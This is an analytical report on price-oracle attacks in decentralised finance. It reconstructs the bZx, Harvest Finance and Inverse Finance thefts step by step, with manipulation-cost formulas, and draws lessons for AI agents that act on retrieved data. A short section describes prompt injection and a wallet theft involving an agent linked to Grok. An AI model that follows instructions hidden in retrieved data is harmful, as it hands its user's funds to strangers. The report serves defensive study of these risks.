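# Oracle attacks in decentralised finance and their lessons for AI agents that act on external data

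## Smart contracts, price oracles, flash loans and AI agents

An oracle attack is a theft carried out by corrupting the outside data on which an automatic program acts. Most of the known cases come from decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs on a blockchain provide lending, trading and similar services without a bank or a broker. A lending program takes the price of a borrower's collateral from an outside source, and anyone who can push that price up can borrow more than the collateral is worth and never repay. Language models that search the web, trade and make payments have a comparable weakness, because their next step depends on pages, messages and data feeds that strangers can write.

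### Why a program on a blockchain needs an oracle

*SoK* (Gogol, Killer et al., 2024) defines a blockchain as a network of computers that maintains one shared database and only adds to it. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a label that computer scientists give to surveys.) A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically once its conditions are met. No one approves each payment, and payments usually cannot be reversed.

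The computers on the network all run the same contract on the same inputs and must reach the same result. If a contract could open a web page, two computers loading it half a second apart might get different answers, and the network would have no agreed state. So a contract can use only data already on the chain, such as account balances, past transactions and the contents of other contracts. It can use the dollar price of ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) only after somebody records that price on the chain.

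An oracle supplies a smart contract with outside data, usually a price. Some oracles are services that collect prices from ordinary exchanges and write the result to the chain, and their users have to trust whoever runs the service. Other contracts read the price from a trading program on the same blockchain. This removes the company in the middle, but anyone with enough money can then move the price by trading. The economists Rodney Garratt and Cyril Monnet proved that a fully decentralised system cannot make truthful reporting of a public event its only equilibrium, a result quoted in *The Oracle Problem* (2023) on DSHR's Blog. There is always another stable outcome in which the reports are false, so users have to trust some person or market outside the system. *SC03:2026*, the entry on price manipulation in the security foundation OWASP's list of smart-contract risks, classes oracles as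 "trust boundaries".

### One loan, from deposit to liquidation

A lending contract lends out tokens that depositors have put in to earn interest. It identifies a borrower only by a cryptographic key, with no name or credit history, so depositors cannot sue a borrower who fails to repay. The contract therefore requires collateral worth more than the loan. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual requirement as 125% to 150% of the loan.

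Suppose the collateral requirement is 150% and the oracle reports ETH at $2,000. A borrower deposits 10 ETH. The contract uses that price to value the deposit at $20,000, so it will lend up to $13,333 against it. The borrower takes $12,000 in a token that tracks the dollar.

For as long as the loan lasts, the price determines whether the borrower loses collateral, and how much. In this simple version the 150% rule applies throughout, so the 10 ETH of collateral must stay above $18,000, which means ETH must stay above $1,800. If the price falls to $1,750, the borrower can add collateral or repay. Otherwise a liquidator, who can be any outsider, may pay off the $12,000 debt and take collateral at a discount. With a 5% bonus, the liquidator receives ETH worth $12,600, which is 7.2 ETH at that price. If ETH drops below $1,200 before any liquidator acts, the collateral no longer covers the loan,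 and the depositors bear the shortfall, known as bad debt.

Suppose the oracle reports a price of $6,000 while ETH really trades at $2,000. The same 10 ETH now count as $60,000 and support a loan of $40,000. The borrower keeps the $40,000 and abandons collateral worth $20,000, leaving depositors with the loss. If the oracle instead reports $1,400, a sound loan becomes open to liquidation. The $12,000 repayment then buys 9 ETH, worth $18,000 elsewhere, at the borrower's expense. In both cases the contract runs exactly as its programmers wrote it. DSHR's Blog takes these patterns from work by Torgin Mackinga and colleagues, who call them the under-collateralised loan attack and the liquidation attack.

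### How a pool sets a price, and what it costs to move one

Much on-chain trading goes through liquidity pools. A liquidity pool holds reserves of two tokens that anyone can trade against, and a formula sets the price. In the simplest design, the constant-product pool, the reserves are x of one token and y of the other, and every trade must leave x times y unchanged (fees aside). The first token's spot price, which is its price at one moment, is y/x units of the second token.

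Qin and colleagues illustrate the rule with a pool of 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. The product is 100 and the spot price of one WBTC is 1 ETH. If a trader pays in 10 ETH, the pool holds 20 ETH and must keep 5 WBTC to hold the product at 100, so the trader receives the other 5. The trader has paid 2 ETH per WBTC, double the opening price. Traders call this difference slippage.

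An oracle's price depends on the state of the pool after the trade. The pool now holds 20 ETH and 5 WBTC, so one purchase has quadrupled the spot price that a lending contract would read, to 20/5, or 4 ETH. In general, to multiply the price by a factor f, a buyer has to multiply the ETH reserve y by √f, which means paying in y(√f − 1). A fourfold rise takes 10 ETH in the small pool and 1,000 ETH in a pool with 1,000 of each token, where paying in 10 ETH would raise the price by only about 2%. Tokens that few people trade are easy targets because their pools tend to be small.

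However, if the trader sells the 5 WBTC straight back, the formula returns the 10 ETH and the trader loses only the trading fees. The risk is that an arbitrageur, a trader who profits by removing price differences, sells to the pool first. The arbitrageur can buy 5 WBTC elsewhere for 5 ETH and sell them into the distorted pool for 10 ETH, which returns the pool to 10 ETH and 10 WBTC. The arbitrageur gains 5 ETH, and the manipulator is left with WBTC worth 5 ETH after paying 10 ETH.

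The cost of manipulation is the minimum an attacker must lose to move a reported value by a given factor. Quadrupling the value in this pool costs about 5 ETH if arbitrageurs have time to act and close to nothing if they do not.

### Flash loans

Blockchain transactions are atomic, meaning that either all of a transaction's steps take effect or none do. A contract can set a condition on a transaction, and if the condition fails, the network discards all the transaction's changes.

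A flash loan is issued and repaid within a single transaction. The lending contract transfers the tokens without collateral, and the borrower can use them for anything, in as many steps as fit into the transaction. At the end, the contract checks whether the borrower has returned the tokens with the fee. If not, the transaction fails and all its steps are reversed, including the loan. Unless the contract has a bug, the lender cannot lose the tokens, so it has no reason to check the borrower's identity or assets. The loan can be as large as the lender's pool.

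By September 2020 the largest flash loan pool, at the lending platform Aave, held more than $1 billion. Aave charged a fee of 0.09%, so borrowing $10 million cost $9,000. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September 2020, most of them for arbitrage and liquidations. On 31 July 2020, for example, an arbitrageur borrowed about $2.05 million, made two trades between dollar-tracking tokens and kept roughly $16,000.

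Atomicity also removes the manipulator's main risk. No other trade can occur between the steps of a single transaction, so arbitrageurs cannot trade against a distorted price until the attacker has finished using it. A failed attempt costs little more than the transaction fee. In February 2020, the first attackers to combine flash loans with price manipulation took about $350,000 and $600,000 in two attacks through the trading and lending platform bZx.

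Flash loans let people without money carry out large attacks, but a price can be falsified without them. A flash loan must be repaid within the transaction that issues it, so it helps only against an oracle that responds within that transaction. Against a slower oracle, the attacker needs capital they can hold for longer, and many attackers evidently have it. *POMABuster*, a study of price oracle attacks on Ethereum by Xi, Wang and Pattabiraman, found that attacks spread over several transactions had become much more frequent than those confined to one.

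The standard defences follow from how a pool sets its price. A time-weighted average price (TWAP) averages the price over a set period, so an attacker has to sustain the distortion while arbitrageurs trade against it. Aggregation combines several sources into one value, for example by a mean or a median, in the hope that nobody can move enough of them at once. A circuit breaker rejects a value or halts action when a reading crosses a limit. David Schwed of the security firm Halborn recommended such automatic pauses to DeFi developers, arguing that briefly inconveniencing users is better than letting a protocol be drained. That is reasonable as long as the pause itself does no damage, but a pause can cause harm in a lending market, because prices keep moving while borrowers and liquidators wait.

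### AI agents and what they read

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as searching, trading or paying. It works in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a request, such as a web search. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the longer input and writes its next request, which may be another search or a payment. In this report, "retrieved data" means everything added to the input in this way, including pages, documents, messages and tool output.

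The model receives the user's instructions and the retrieved data together, as text. Formatting and training help it tell them apart but do not guarantee that it will. Prompt injection is text in retrieved data that an AI agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, lost funds in 2026 in a theft that used prompt injection.

A lending contract takes a number from a price feed. That number can be wrong, but it cannot instruct the contract to send its reserves to a stranger. The data an AI agent retrieves can also be wrong, but it can contain instructions as well. A defence that checks whether facts are true may not stop malicious instructions.

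An AI agent may also retrieve data from several sources that look independent but that one party controls, a situation known as synthetic consensus. The closest equivalent in DeFi is an average price across several markets that one trader can move together.

Smart contracts are also more predictable than AI agents. A smart contract is deterministic, and *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) lists the ability to simulate a transaction privately before sending it among an attacker's ordinary capabilities, so the attacker can know the outcome in advance. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) points out that a language model's output varies from one run to the next even on identical input. Researchers who test agents therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. A low rate is less reassuring if the attacker can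 try again for free.

Despite these differences, contracts and agents share a structure in which an automatic actor relies on an outside source and someone gains if that source gives a false value. The lending contract relies on the pool price, and the dishonest borrower gains if it is false. An agent that shops on its user's behalf might rely on a page of product reviews, and the seller might gain if they are false. The presence of someone who gains separates an attack from an ordinary error. A source can be accurate for years because nobody has had a reason to corrupt it, then fail on the first day that a false value is worth more than it costs to produce. A good record of accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the source will hold up once real money depends on it.

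The two settings also overlap when an AI agent holds a wallet, because the agent can be misled by what it reads and cannot reverse the transactions it then makes. Algithami notes that a mistake in an agent's request to a weather service results in some wrong information, whereas a mistake in a blockchain transaction can cause a permanent loss.

### How large the losses have been

The record of DeFi incidents is short. Zhou and colleagues found 181 incidents of all kinds on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains between 30 April 2018 and 30 April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion.

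They name price oracle attacks as the most frequent type, at 15%. Their detailed table does not quite support this. It lists 28 incidents (15%) under on-chain oracle manipulation, but 44 (24%) under missing program logic or missing sanity checks. Oracle manipulation was the most common way to exploit a protocol's design, as distinct from a mistake in its code. The categories overlap because one incident could carry several labels.

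Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022. It put the losses at $403.2 million in its web post on the subject and in a chart in its 2023 crime report, but at $386.2 million in the text beside the chart. The chart also shows losses of $65.0 million in 2020 and $399.1 million in 2021. The attack on the exchange Mango Markets accounts for $117 million of the 2022 figure. Thefts from DeFi protocols totalled $3.1 billion that year, so oracle manipulation made up about 13% of them, using the higher figure.

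*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) gives the most recent total, based on 218 incidents in the rekt.news archive between 1 January 2022 and 27 March 2026. Oracle and price manipulation was the main cause of 43 incidents, about a fifth, but accounted for only $666 million (8.6%) of the $7.76 billion lost. Stolen keys and phishing cost far more. The average oracle attack took $15.5 million, compared with $42.1 million for a stolen private key.

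The counts of 41 attacks in one year and 43 in more than four do not show that the problem has nearly gone away, because the sources select and classify incidents differently. Beyer's archive has only 46 incidents of every kind for 2022, so it must leave out many of the smaller attacks that Chainalysis included. Beyer also gives each incident one main cause and keeps a separate category for flash loans, with five incidents and $266 million, some of which another analyst might file under price manipulation. *SoK: Root Cause of $1 Billion Loss* (2025) uses a still narrower selection of 50 large exploits from 2022 to early 2025, and attributes 13 of them, and $279.75 million, to price manipulation.

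DeFi projects pay auditing firms to inspect their code. By Beyer's count, oracle and price problems rose from about 2% of these firms' published findings in 2022 to between 6% and 7% in 2025. The rise could reflect more flawed contracts or more attentive auditors, and the figures don't show which.

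## The bZx attacks of 2020 and prices read at a single moment

Thieves took money from the lending and trading platform bZx twice in February 2020, three days apart. CoinDesk's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About the DeFi Flash Loan Attack* ranked bZx as the eighth-largest DeFi project of the time. The two thefts exploited different weaknesses, though people often discuss them as one event because both began with a flash loan and pushed the price in a small pool far from the market price. In the first, bZx bought a token at three times its market price because a safety check did not run. Only the second was an oracle attack, in which bZx lent too much because the exchange rate it read was false.

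### The first attack: a check that did not run

Trading on margin means putting up a deposit and borrowing the rest of the stake from the platform. On 15 February an attacker used margin trading on bZx to make the platform place a very large order in a very small market. Qin and colleagues reconstructed the steps from the blockchain's records. The attacker took a flash loan of 10,000 ETH from dYdX, a trading platform, and deposited 5,500 ETH of it with another lender, Compound, to borrow 112 WBTC. They then put up 1,300 ETH on bZx to bet that WBTC would rise against ETH. bZx added 4,338 ETH of its lenders' money and used the total to buy WBTC on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on liquidity pools.

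The Uniswap pool held 2,818 ETH and 77 WBTC, so one WBTC was priced at about 37 ETH. bZx paid in 5,638 ETH, twice the pool's ETH reserve, and received 51 WBTC at an average of 110 ETH each. The attacker then sold the 112 WBTC borrowed from Compound into the pool, which was now full of bZx's ETH, and received 6,871 ETH. Together with the money the attacker still had, this was enough to repay the flash loan. Over the next two days the attacker bought 112 WBTC at ordinary prices, repaid Compound and recovered the 5,500 ETH. The profit was 1,194 ETH, which Qin and colleagues value at about $350,000.

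bZx's lenders had supplied 4,338 ETH and now had a claim on 51 WBTC worth about 2,007 ETH, so they lost 2,331 ETH. That is nearly twice the attacker's profit. Most of the difference was there for arbitrageurs to collect, because the attacker's sale had pushed WBTC on Uniswap well below its market price.

bZx's contracts contained a check that should have cancelled the trade, but they did not call it properly. OpenZeppelin (2020), a security firm, explains that the code wrongly marked the loan as having more than enough collateral and so skipped the test. The finance professor Jayanth Varma adds a useful detail. According to Varma, in *bZx attack translated into mainstream finance*, the check would have valued the WBTC with an outside price feed and found the position about 2,300 ETH short. If so, bZx had access to a price that would have stopped the theft and failed to look at it.

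For this reason the former Google engineer Korantin Auguste, whose analysis The Block's *bZx exploit* summarised, concluded that the flaw was not an oracle bug. Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* agrees, explaining that the attacker chose Uniswap because large orders moved its price, and that bZx was not using that price to value anything. *Flash Crash for Cash* (Oosthoek, 2021) classifies both thefts as price oracle attacks, which hides the difference between them.

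Varma also doubts that speed was the main problem. Most of the attacker's gain sat in the Compound position for two days, where anyone could see it. In ordinary finance, a court could have found that the same person owned the winning and losing positions and used the winning one to cover the loss, but bZx had no way to do this.

### The second attack: a false exchange rate

The second theft, on 18 February, involved sUSD, a Synthetix token designed to be worth one dollar. bZx accepted sUSD as collateral for loans of ETH. It took the exchange rate from two venues on the same blockchain, Uniswap and Kyber. Kyber collects quotes from several token reserves. The market rate that day was about 268 sUSD per ETH. If the rate falls, each sUSD counts as more ETH, so a borrower can take out more ETH against the same deposit.

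According to *Flashot* (Cao, Zou and Cheng, 2021), the attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH from bZx itself, which charged no fee. The attacker spent 900 ETH on sUSD across Uniswap and Kyber, which drove the rates down to 106 and 108 sUSD per ETH respectively. The attacker then spent another 3,518 ETH on sUSD at Synthetix, which was still selling it for about a dollar. Finally, the attacker deposited all the purchased sUSD, about 1.1 million tokens, in bZx as collateral for a loan of 6,799 ETH.

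bZx required collateral worth 150% of a loan. At the market rate, that means 402 sUSD for every ETH borrowed, and the deposit would have supported a loan of about 2,730 ETH. At the rate of 108, the requirement fell to about 163 sUSD per ETH, and the same deposit supported a loan two and a half times as large. The collateral was really worth 4,099 ETH, so the borrower had no reason ever to repay 6,799. After returning the flash loan, the attacker had 2,381 ETH left, or about $635,000. The whole theft took one transaction.

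The lenders lost 2,700 ETH, the gap between the loan and the true value of the collateral. According to *DeFi Project bZx Exploited for Second Time in a Week* (2020), bZx said it would cover the shortfall so that users would not have to.

The attacker gained 319 ETH less than the lenders lost, because distorting the rate cost that much. Mudit (2020), in *bZx Hacked Again! Hacker made more than 2378 ETH*, noticed this gap on the day of the attack, with slightly different figures, and traced it to whoever sold the attacker overpriced sUSD. samczsun (2020), in *So you want to use a price oracle*, says that the attacker later sold the sUSD back to Kyber, which would have recovered some of that money. But in the flows that Qin and colleagues traced, the attacker had no sUSD left to sell, because all of it was in bZx.

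The two thefts also called for different remedies. In The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020), Kistner of bZx said that fuller testing and formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, could have helped against the first, but thought an economic audit would have been particularly valuable against the second. Testing can find a check that never runs, but it is less likely to find the fault in a contract that works as intended but relies on a price that somebody else controls.

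### Why reading two venues did not help

bZx had known about this kind of attack for five months. In September 2019 the security researcher samczsun, in *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, showed that a borrower could briefly inflate the value of collateral on bZx and on another platform, DDEX, "with minimal to no loss". No one had yet stolen anything this way from either platform. DDEX responded with fixed limits, so that its oracle could not value DAI, another dollar-tracking token, below $0.95 or above $1.05. bZx first restricted the tokens it accepted and, after samczsun found ways around the restriction, added a spread check.

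A spread check compares the rate for buying a token with the rate for selling it. Kyber looked for the best quote in each direction, so if one reserve's price was inflated and another's was accurate, it returned the inflated price for selling the token and the accurate price for buying it. Because the two rates differed, the contract refused the loan. samczsun pointed out that this works only if each token has at least one reserve that an attacker cannot manipulate. That was true of the tokens bZx accepted in 2019 but not of sUSD in February 2020.

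The attacker moved the price on both venues, so neither gave an accurate price to check the other against. The venues were not fully separate either. OpenZeppelin says bZx got a price from Kyber, which got it from Uniswap, and that the attacker used this dependency to get around the check. According to Qin and colleagues, bZx used the more cautious of its two readings, 108 instead of 106, which made the loan only about 2% smaller.

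Moving the rate took about 540 ETH on Uniswap and 360 ETH on Kyber, so the second venue raised the cost of the attack but left it profitable. Mudit and Oosthoek both describe bZx as relying on a single price oracle, which is close to right in practice. bZx did not check the unmanipulated price available on the same blockchain at Synthetix, where the attacker was buying most of the collateral. Better rules for combining prices from different pools can make an attack more expensive, but they cannot recover a correct price when all the readings are wrong.

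samczsun traced the mistake to two meanings of an accurate price. For an exchange, a rate is accurate if someone can trade at it. For a lender, it is accurate only if it is close to the token's fair market value. The rate of 108 was correct in the exchange's sense, since a trader really could have made a small swap at about that rate. It was useless for valuing 1.1 million sUSD.

### What it costs to move a price

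Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, set out what an attacker loses by moving the price in a constant-product pool. (AMM stands for automated market maker, a contract that runs a liquidity pool.) Let y be the quote reserve, which is the pool's holding of the token in which the price is stated. To multiply the price by r, the attacker pays in y(√r − 1), as before, and receives tokens worth y(1 − 1/√r) at the original price. The loss is the difference, leaving out fees:

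cost = y(√r + 1/√r − 2)

Dividing the price by r costs the same as multiplying it by r.

If the pool has a quote reserve of $1 million, the attacker must spend about $414,000 to double the price. The attacker receives tokens worth about $293,000 on other markets and so loses about $121,000, which arbitrageurs collect when they bring the pool back to the market price. Smaller distortions are disproportionately cheap. To raise the price by 10%, the attacker spends about $49,000 and loses about $2,300.

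The formula values the attacker's tokens at the outside price. If the attacker instead sells them back to the pool in the same transaction, after the lending contract has read the price, no arbitrageur can trade in between and the attacker loses only the fees. At 0.3% on each trade, the round trip would cost roughly $2,000 instead of $121,000. samczsun compares relying on such a price to "reading the weight on a scale before it's finished settling".

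The second bZx attacker did not reverse the trades and so paid the full cost. Before the attack, the Uniswap pool held about 880 ETH and its rate was 277 sUSD per ETH. The formula gives a loss of a little over 200 ETH for moving that rate to 106, and the actual purchase lost about 195 ETH, valued at the market rate. The rest of the 319 ETH was lost on Kyber, whose reserve used a different pricing formula.

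Müller and colleagues propose that an oracle is safe when manipulating it costs much more than an attacker could gain from the false price. bZx was far from meeting this condition. Distorting the rate cost 319 ETH, and the false rate led bZx to lend 2,700 ETH more than the collateral was worth. These amounts were largely unrelated, because the cost depended on the size of the pools and the potential loss depended on how much bZx would lend against sUSD. A lender can therefore become less safe by attracting more deposits, even if its oracle does not change.

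### Harvest Finance

On 26 October 2020 the same weakness cost far more at Harvest Finance, a service that pooled users' deposits in vaults and invested them on other platforms to earn a return. Each depositor held shares in a vault, and the vault priced its shares partly from the current state of a pool on Curve, an exchange for tokens of similar value. The attacker made a trade on Curve that lowered the apparent value of the vault's holdings, bought shares cheaply, reversed the trade and redeemed the shares at the normal price. Harvest Finance's *fUSDC/fUSDT Economic Attack Oct 26 2020* says that the attacker did this repeatedly and users first noticed when their balances dropped. Harvest had made no loan to the attacker, so a collateral requirement could not have helped, and the other depositors bore the loss through their shares. Estimates of the amount taken differ. The Block's *DeFi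 protocol Harvest Finance exploited, attacker drained $33.8M and then returned $2.5M* (2020) gives one in its title, while Cao and colleagues put the attacker's proceeds at $26.6 million. In a statement quoted by BeInCrypto, Harvest accepted responsibility for what it called an "engineering error". According to Oosthoek, three reputable firms had audited the contract.

### Were flash loans the cause?

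Flash loans were new to most people in early 2020, and the thefts made them notorious. bZx's chief executive called the flash loan "just a tool" in the report announcing that the company would cover the second loss. bZx had an obvious interest in saying so, since it had offered the flash loan and relied on the bad price. But several outside analysts reached a similar view. Quantstamp wrote that the flash loans "worked as intended" and gave the attackers enough capital to move thin markets. Qin and colleagues called them "merely a mechanism that accelerates these attacks". Oosthoek added that a flash loan needs a flaw in some other contract to do harm.

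The second bZx attack needed a bad price but did not need a flash loan. If bZx had read a correct price, the loan would have gained the attacker nothing, and the transaction would have failed because the attacker could not have repaid it. Without flash loans, someone with 4,418 ETH (about $1.2 million) could have made the same trades with their own money and recovered it within the same transaction. Money did not limit the size of the theft either. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH but left more than 3,000 of it unused because, according to Mudit, Synthetix had no more sUSD to sell.

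Attackers could also manipulate prices without flash loans. In December 2019, as samczsun recounts, a trader repeatedly moved the price of MKR, the voting token of the lending project MakerDAO, by buying and selling it on Uniswap. The trader profited from matching bets on Synthetix, whose price feed came from outside the blockchain but apparently depended on the Uniswap price. The trader waited between the steps, so a flash loan could not have supplied the money.

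The case for blaming flash loans is that they let more people carry out an attack. In the worked example above, the attacker needs $414,000 to make the trade and risks losing $121,000. A flash loan removes the need to own the $414,000. Putting both trades into one transaction removes most of the $121,000 loss, but a rich attacker can do that without a flash loan. Flash loans therefore made manipulation possible for people who lacked the money, without making it cheaper for those who already had it. OpenZeppelin estimated the upfront cost of the bZx attacks at around $10.

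OpenZeppelin argues that many systems were designed on the unstated assumption that there were no "whales", or holders of enormous sums, apart from their own founders. Its main example concerns voting rather than prices. Anyone with about $20 million of MKR could have taken control of MakerDAO's voting system and seized its funds, and a flash loan could in principle have supplied the tokens. At the time there was not enough MKR available to borrow, and MakerDAO introduced a 24-hour delay on voting decisions before anyone tried. Here the flash loan would have turned a remote danger into a practical one, so "merely" understates what it adds.

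The record for the rest of 2020 fits both sides. Cao and colleagues list nine major attacks that used flash loans between February and December, with proceeds growing from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. They class five as oracle manipulation and two as pump-and-arbitrage attacks like the first one on bZx. The other two exploited reentrancy, a coding error that lets an outsider call a contract again before it has finished updating its records. Attackers can evidently use flash loans to exploit whatever flaw is available. But the list doesn't show how many thefts would have happened without the loans, and DeFi was growing so fast that year that thefts would probably have increased anyway. The timing of the bZx thefts suggests that flash loans played a part, since samczsun described the weakness in September 2019 but the thefts came in February 2020, the month after Aave began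 to advertise flash loans widely.

The most plausible interpretation is that bad price sources caused the oracle attacks, while flash loans greatly increased the number of people who could exploit those sources. OWASP's 2026 list of smart-contract risks has separate entries for the two. In its guide to the list, the auditing firm Zealynx says attackers usually take out a flash loan for capital, then manipulate an oracle to skew a reference price.

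Oosthoek points out that blocking flash loans would therefore have left the weakness in place for anyone with capital from elsewhere. samczsun suggests a delay of even one block (the batch in which a blockchain records transactions) between when a user enters and leaves a system. This forces the manipulator to hold a position while arbitrageurs can trade against it, whether or not the money is borrowed. The delay is less effective if the manipulator can pay whoever orders the transactions to keep arbitrageurs out. A time-weighted average price has a similar effect, but it reacts more slowly when the market really moves.

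## The Inverse Finance attack of 2022 and time-weighted prices

In March 2020, a month after the bZx thefts, the developers of Uniswap published a new version of their exchange that let other contracts read an average price instead of a momentary one. Lending projects adopted these averages to defend against manipulation. One of these projects, Inverse Finance, used a time-weighted average price (TWAP) to value its own token, INV. On 2 April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $15 million from Inverse Finance, using INV worth well under $1 million as collateral.

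### How a contract computes an average price

Storing every past price on a blockchain would be expensive, so Uniswap keeps a running total. Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson (2020), in *Uniswap v2 Core*, describe a counter in each pool. The pool adds each price to the counter, multiplied by the number of seconds for which that price lasted. To get an average, another contract reads the counter at the start of a period (a₁ at time t₁) and again at the end (a₂ at time t₂), then divides the increase by the time elapsed:

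TWAP = (a₂ − a₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose a token trades at $100 for 20 minutes and at $106 for the next 10. The counter rises by 100 × 1,200 plus 106 × 600, which is 183,600. Dividing by 1,800 seconds gives a time-weighted average price of $102.

The pool counts only the price at the end of a block. A trader who pushes the price up and back down within one transaction does not change the counter, so the second bZx attack would have failed against it. To affect the average, a manipulator has to leave the false price in place until the next block, and in the meantime anyone can trade against that price.

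The pool stores only the current total, so a lender that uses a half-hour average has to save an earlier reading itself. Its programmers must make sure that the reading is old enough, and Inverse's oracle went wrong at this step.

Uniswap's second version averages prices using an arithmetic mean. The third version adds up the logarithms of prices, which produces a geometric mean. If the price is 1 for 99 blocks and 10 for one block, the arithmetic mean is (99 + 10)/100, or 1.09, a rise of 9%. The geometric mean is the hundredth root of 10, about 1.023, a rise of 2.3%. The gap widens quickly with larger distortions. To double the 100-block average by distorting one block, a manipulator must multiply the price in that block by 101 under the arithmetic mean and by 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30, under the geometric mean.

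The geometric mean gives less protection against prices pushed down, however. One block at a tenth of the true price lowers the arithmetic mean by 0.9% and the geometric mean by 2.3%, which matters if the attacker wants to force liquidations. The arithmetic mean also depends on which token the price is quoted in. If ether costs $100 in one block and $300 in the next, its average price is $200. But the average price of a dollar is then 1/150 of an ether, which implies an ether price of $150. Uniswap's second version therefore keeps a separate running total for each token's price.

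### The attack of April 2022

*INV Price Manipulation Incident*, by Inverse's head of growth, Patb (2022), is the project's own account of the attack. The attacker withdrew 901 ETH from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, and used some of it to buy INV on SushiSwap, an exchange built on liquidity pools. Inverse's oracle price for INV jumped to $20,926. The attacker deposited the INV as collateral and borrowed 1,588 ETH, 94 WBTC, about 4 million DOLA (Inverse's dollar-tracking token) and 39 YFI, another project's token. Patb puts the total borrowed at $15.6 million, as does CoinDesk's *DeFi Lender Inverse Finance Exploited for $15.6M* (2022). *Inverse Finance 02 April 2022* (2022), by the security firm CertiK, values the same tokens at about $14.5 million.

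According to CertiK, the pool that set the price held 432 INV and 46 ETH, so one INV cost about 0.11 ETH, or roughly $370. The attacker paid in 300 ETH, which left about 58 INV and 346 ETH in the pool and raised the price to 6 ETH, about 56 times the earlier price. The attacker then used another 200 ETH to buy INV at lower prices in a different pool. The attacker spent about $1.7 million in total on 1,746 INV, which would have been worth around $640,000 at the earlier price. At the raised price of $20,926 each, they counted as $36.5 million.

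The oracle was meant to average prices over 30 minutes. According to CertiK, only 15 seconds passed between the attacker's purchases and the loan, but the contract computed a price without checking that the full period had elapsed. The price in the pool at that moment was six ETH, worth about $20,700 that day. The oracle reported a price close to this, so in practice it was using the momentary price instead of a 30-minute average.

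A true half-hour average would have included 15 seconds at 56 times the normal price and 1,785 seconds at the normal price, so it would have risen by about 46%, to some $540. The attacker's INV would then have been valued at about $940,000, far less than the attacker paid for it, and the attack would have lost money. A geometric mean would have risen by only about 3%, but the type of mean makes no difference when the window contains a single price.

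The other problem was the thin market. If the pool had been a hundred times as deep, the same 300 ETH would have raised the price by about 13%. Patb notes that INV had much more liquidity on Coinbase, an ordinary exchange, than in the SushiSwap pool the attacker used. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) names the short time frame as the main cause, while outside commentators at the time stressed the combination of a short time frame and a thin market. Rekt's *Inverse Finance* quotes one of them, ChainLinkGod, who objected to basing an average on "a single thinly traded" pair with a short sample. ChainLinkGod is a community ambassador for Chainlink, a competing source of prices, but the figures support the objection.

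Arbitrage should have limited the damage, because anyone who could move INV between exchanges could buy it for about $370 on one and sell it for $20,000 on another. Patb says that the attacker flooded the network with spam transactions, which hid the attack and removed the usual opportunities for arbitrage. Nobody traded between Coinbase and SushiSwap in time either, according to Patb, which is not surprising given that traders had only 15 seconds to act.

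Inverse lost the money even though it had adopted the recommended defence, a time-weighted average price (TWAP). CertiK considered whether its own auditors would have caught the flaw. It says they would have noticed the dependence on an oracle, and adds that a TWAP can prevent flash loan attacks. That is correct, but the attacker used 500 ETH of their own and needed no flash loan. A reviewer who checked only that the contract had a TWAP would have approved it.

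Inverse paused borrowing on the day of the attack and promised to repay everyone affected. Patb attributed the attack to an error in the oracle's sampling method rather than in Inverse's smart contract. The distinction made little difference to depositors, since Inverse had chosen the oracle.

### The attack of June 2022

A separate theft from Inverse on 16 June 2022 involved a flash loan and no time-weighted average. According to Patb's *June 16th Incident Summary*, the attacker borrowed 27,000 WBTC and traded them into a Curve pool whose shares Inverse accepted as collateral. An outside team had reviewed the oracle for these shares too. The oracle had correct Chainlink prices for the pool's individual tokens, but it calculated the share value from them in a way that a large trade could distort, so the shares appeared to jump in value. The attacker gained about $1.2 million and left Inverse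 with $5.83 million of bad debt, on top of $3.65 million in DOLA still owed from April.

### What it costs to keep a price false

A TWAP protects a lender only because arbitrageurs take money from anyone who holds a price away from the market. Uniswap's developer guide, *Oracles*, gives the rule of thumb that moving a one-hour average by 5% costs about as much as the manipulator would lose to arbitrage and fees by moving the price 5% in every block for an hour. The cost should then rise roughly in proportion to the depth of the pool and the length of the window.

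For a pool with $1 million on the quote side, the cost formula from the previous section gives a loss of about $600 for each 5% distortion. Repeating the distortion in every block for an hour, or 300 blocks at 12 seconds each, would cost about $180,000. In a pool the size of the one used to price INV, it would cost around $28,000.

Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, challenged the assumption that the cost grows in proportion to the window. They showed that a manipulator can distort an arithmetic mean more cheaply with one extreme price in a single block than with a moderate one in every block. The auditing firm ChainSecurity explains their work in *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022), using the example of doubling a 100-block average. By the same formula, a manipulator of the $1 million pool would lose about $12 million by holding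 the price at double for 100 blocks, but about $8 million by raising it to 101 times its level for a single block. With a window of 400 blocks, the losses would be about $49 million and $18 million. A lender that quadruples its window therefore gets little more than twice the protection against large distortions, rather than four times. Uniswap's rule is still the better guide for small distortions.

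Mackinga and colleagues' more serious finding was that manipulation becomes orders of magnitude cheaper when the attacker produces two blocks in a row. Almost all the cost consists of losses to arbitrageurs, so an attacker who can keep them out loses very little. Whoever produces a block decides which transactions go into it, so the attacker can leave a false price at the end of the first block and exclude other people's corrections from the second. The false price then lasts long enough to enter the average before anyone can trade against it. Researchers call the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions maximal extractable value (MEV), and multi-block MEV when it requires control of several blocks in a row.

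### Proof of stake and the order of block producers

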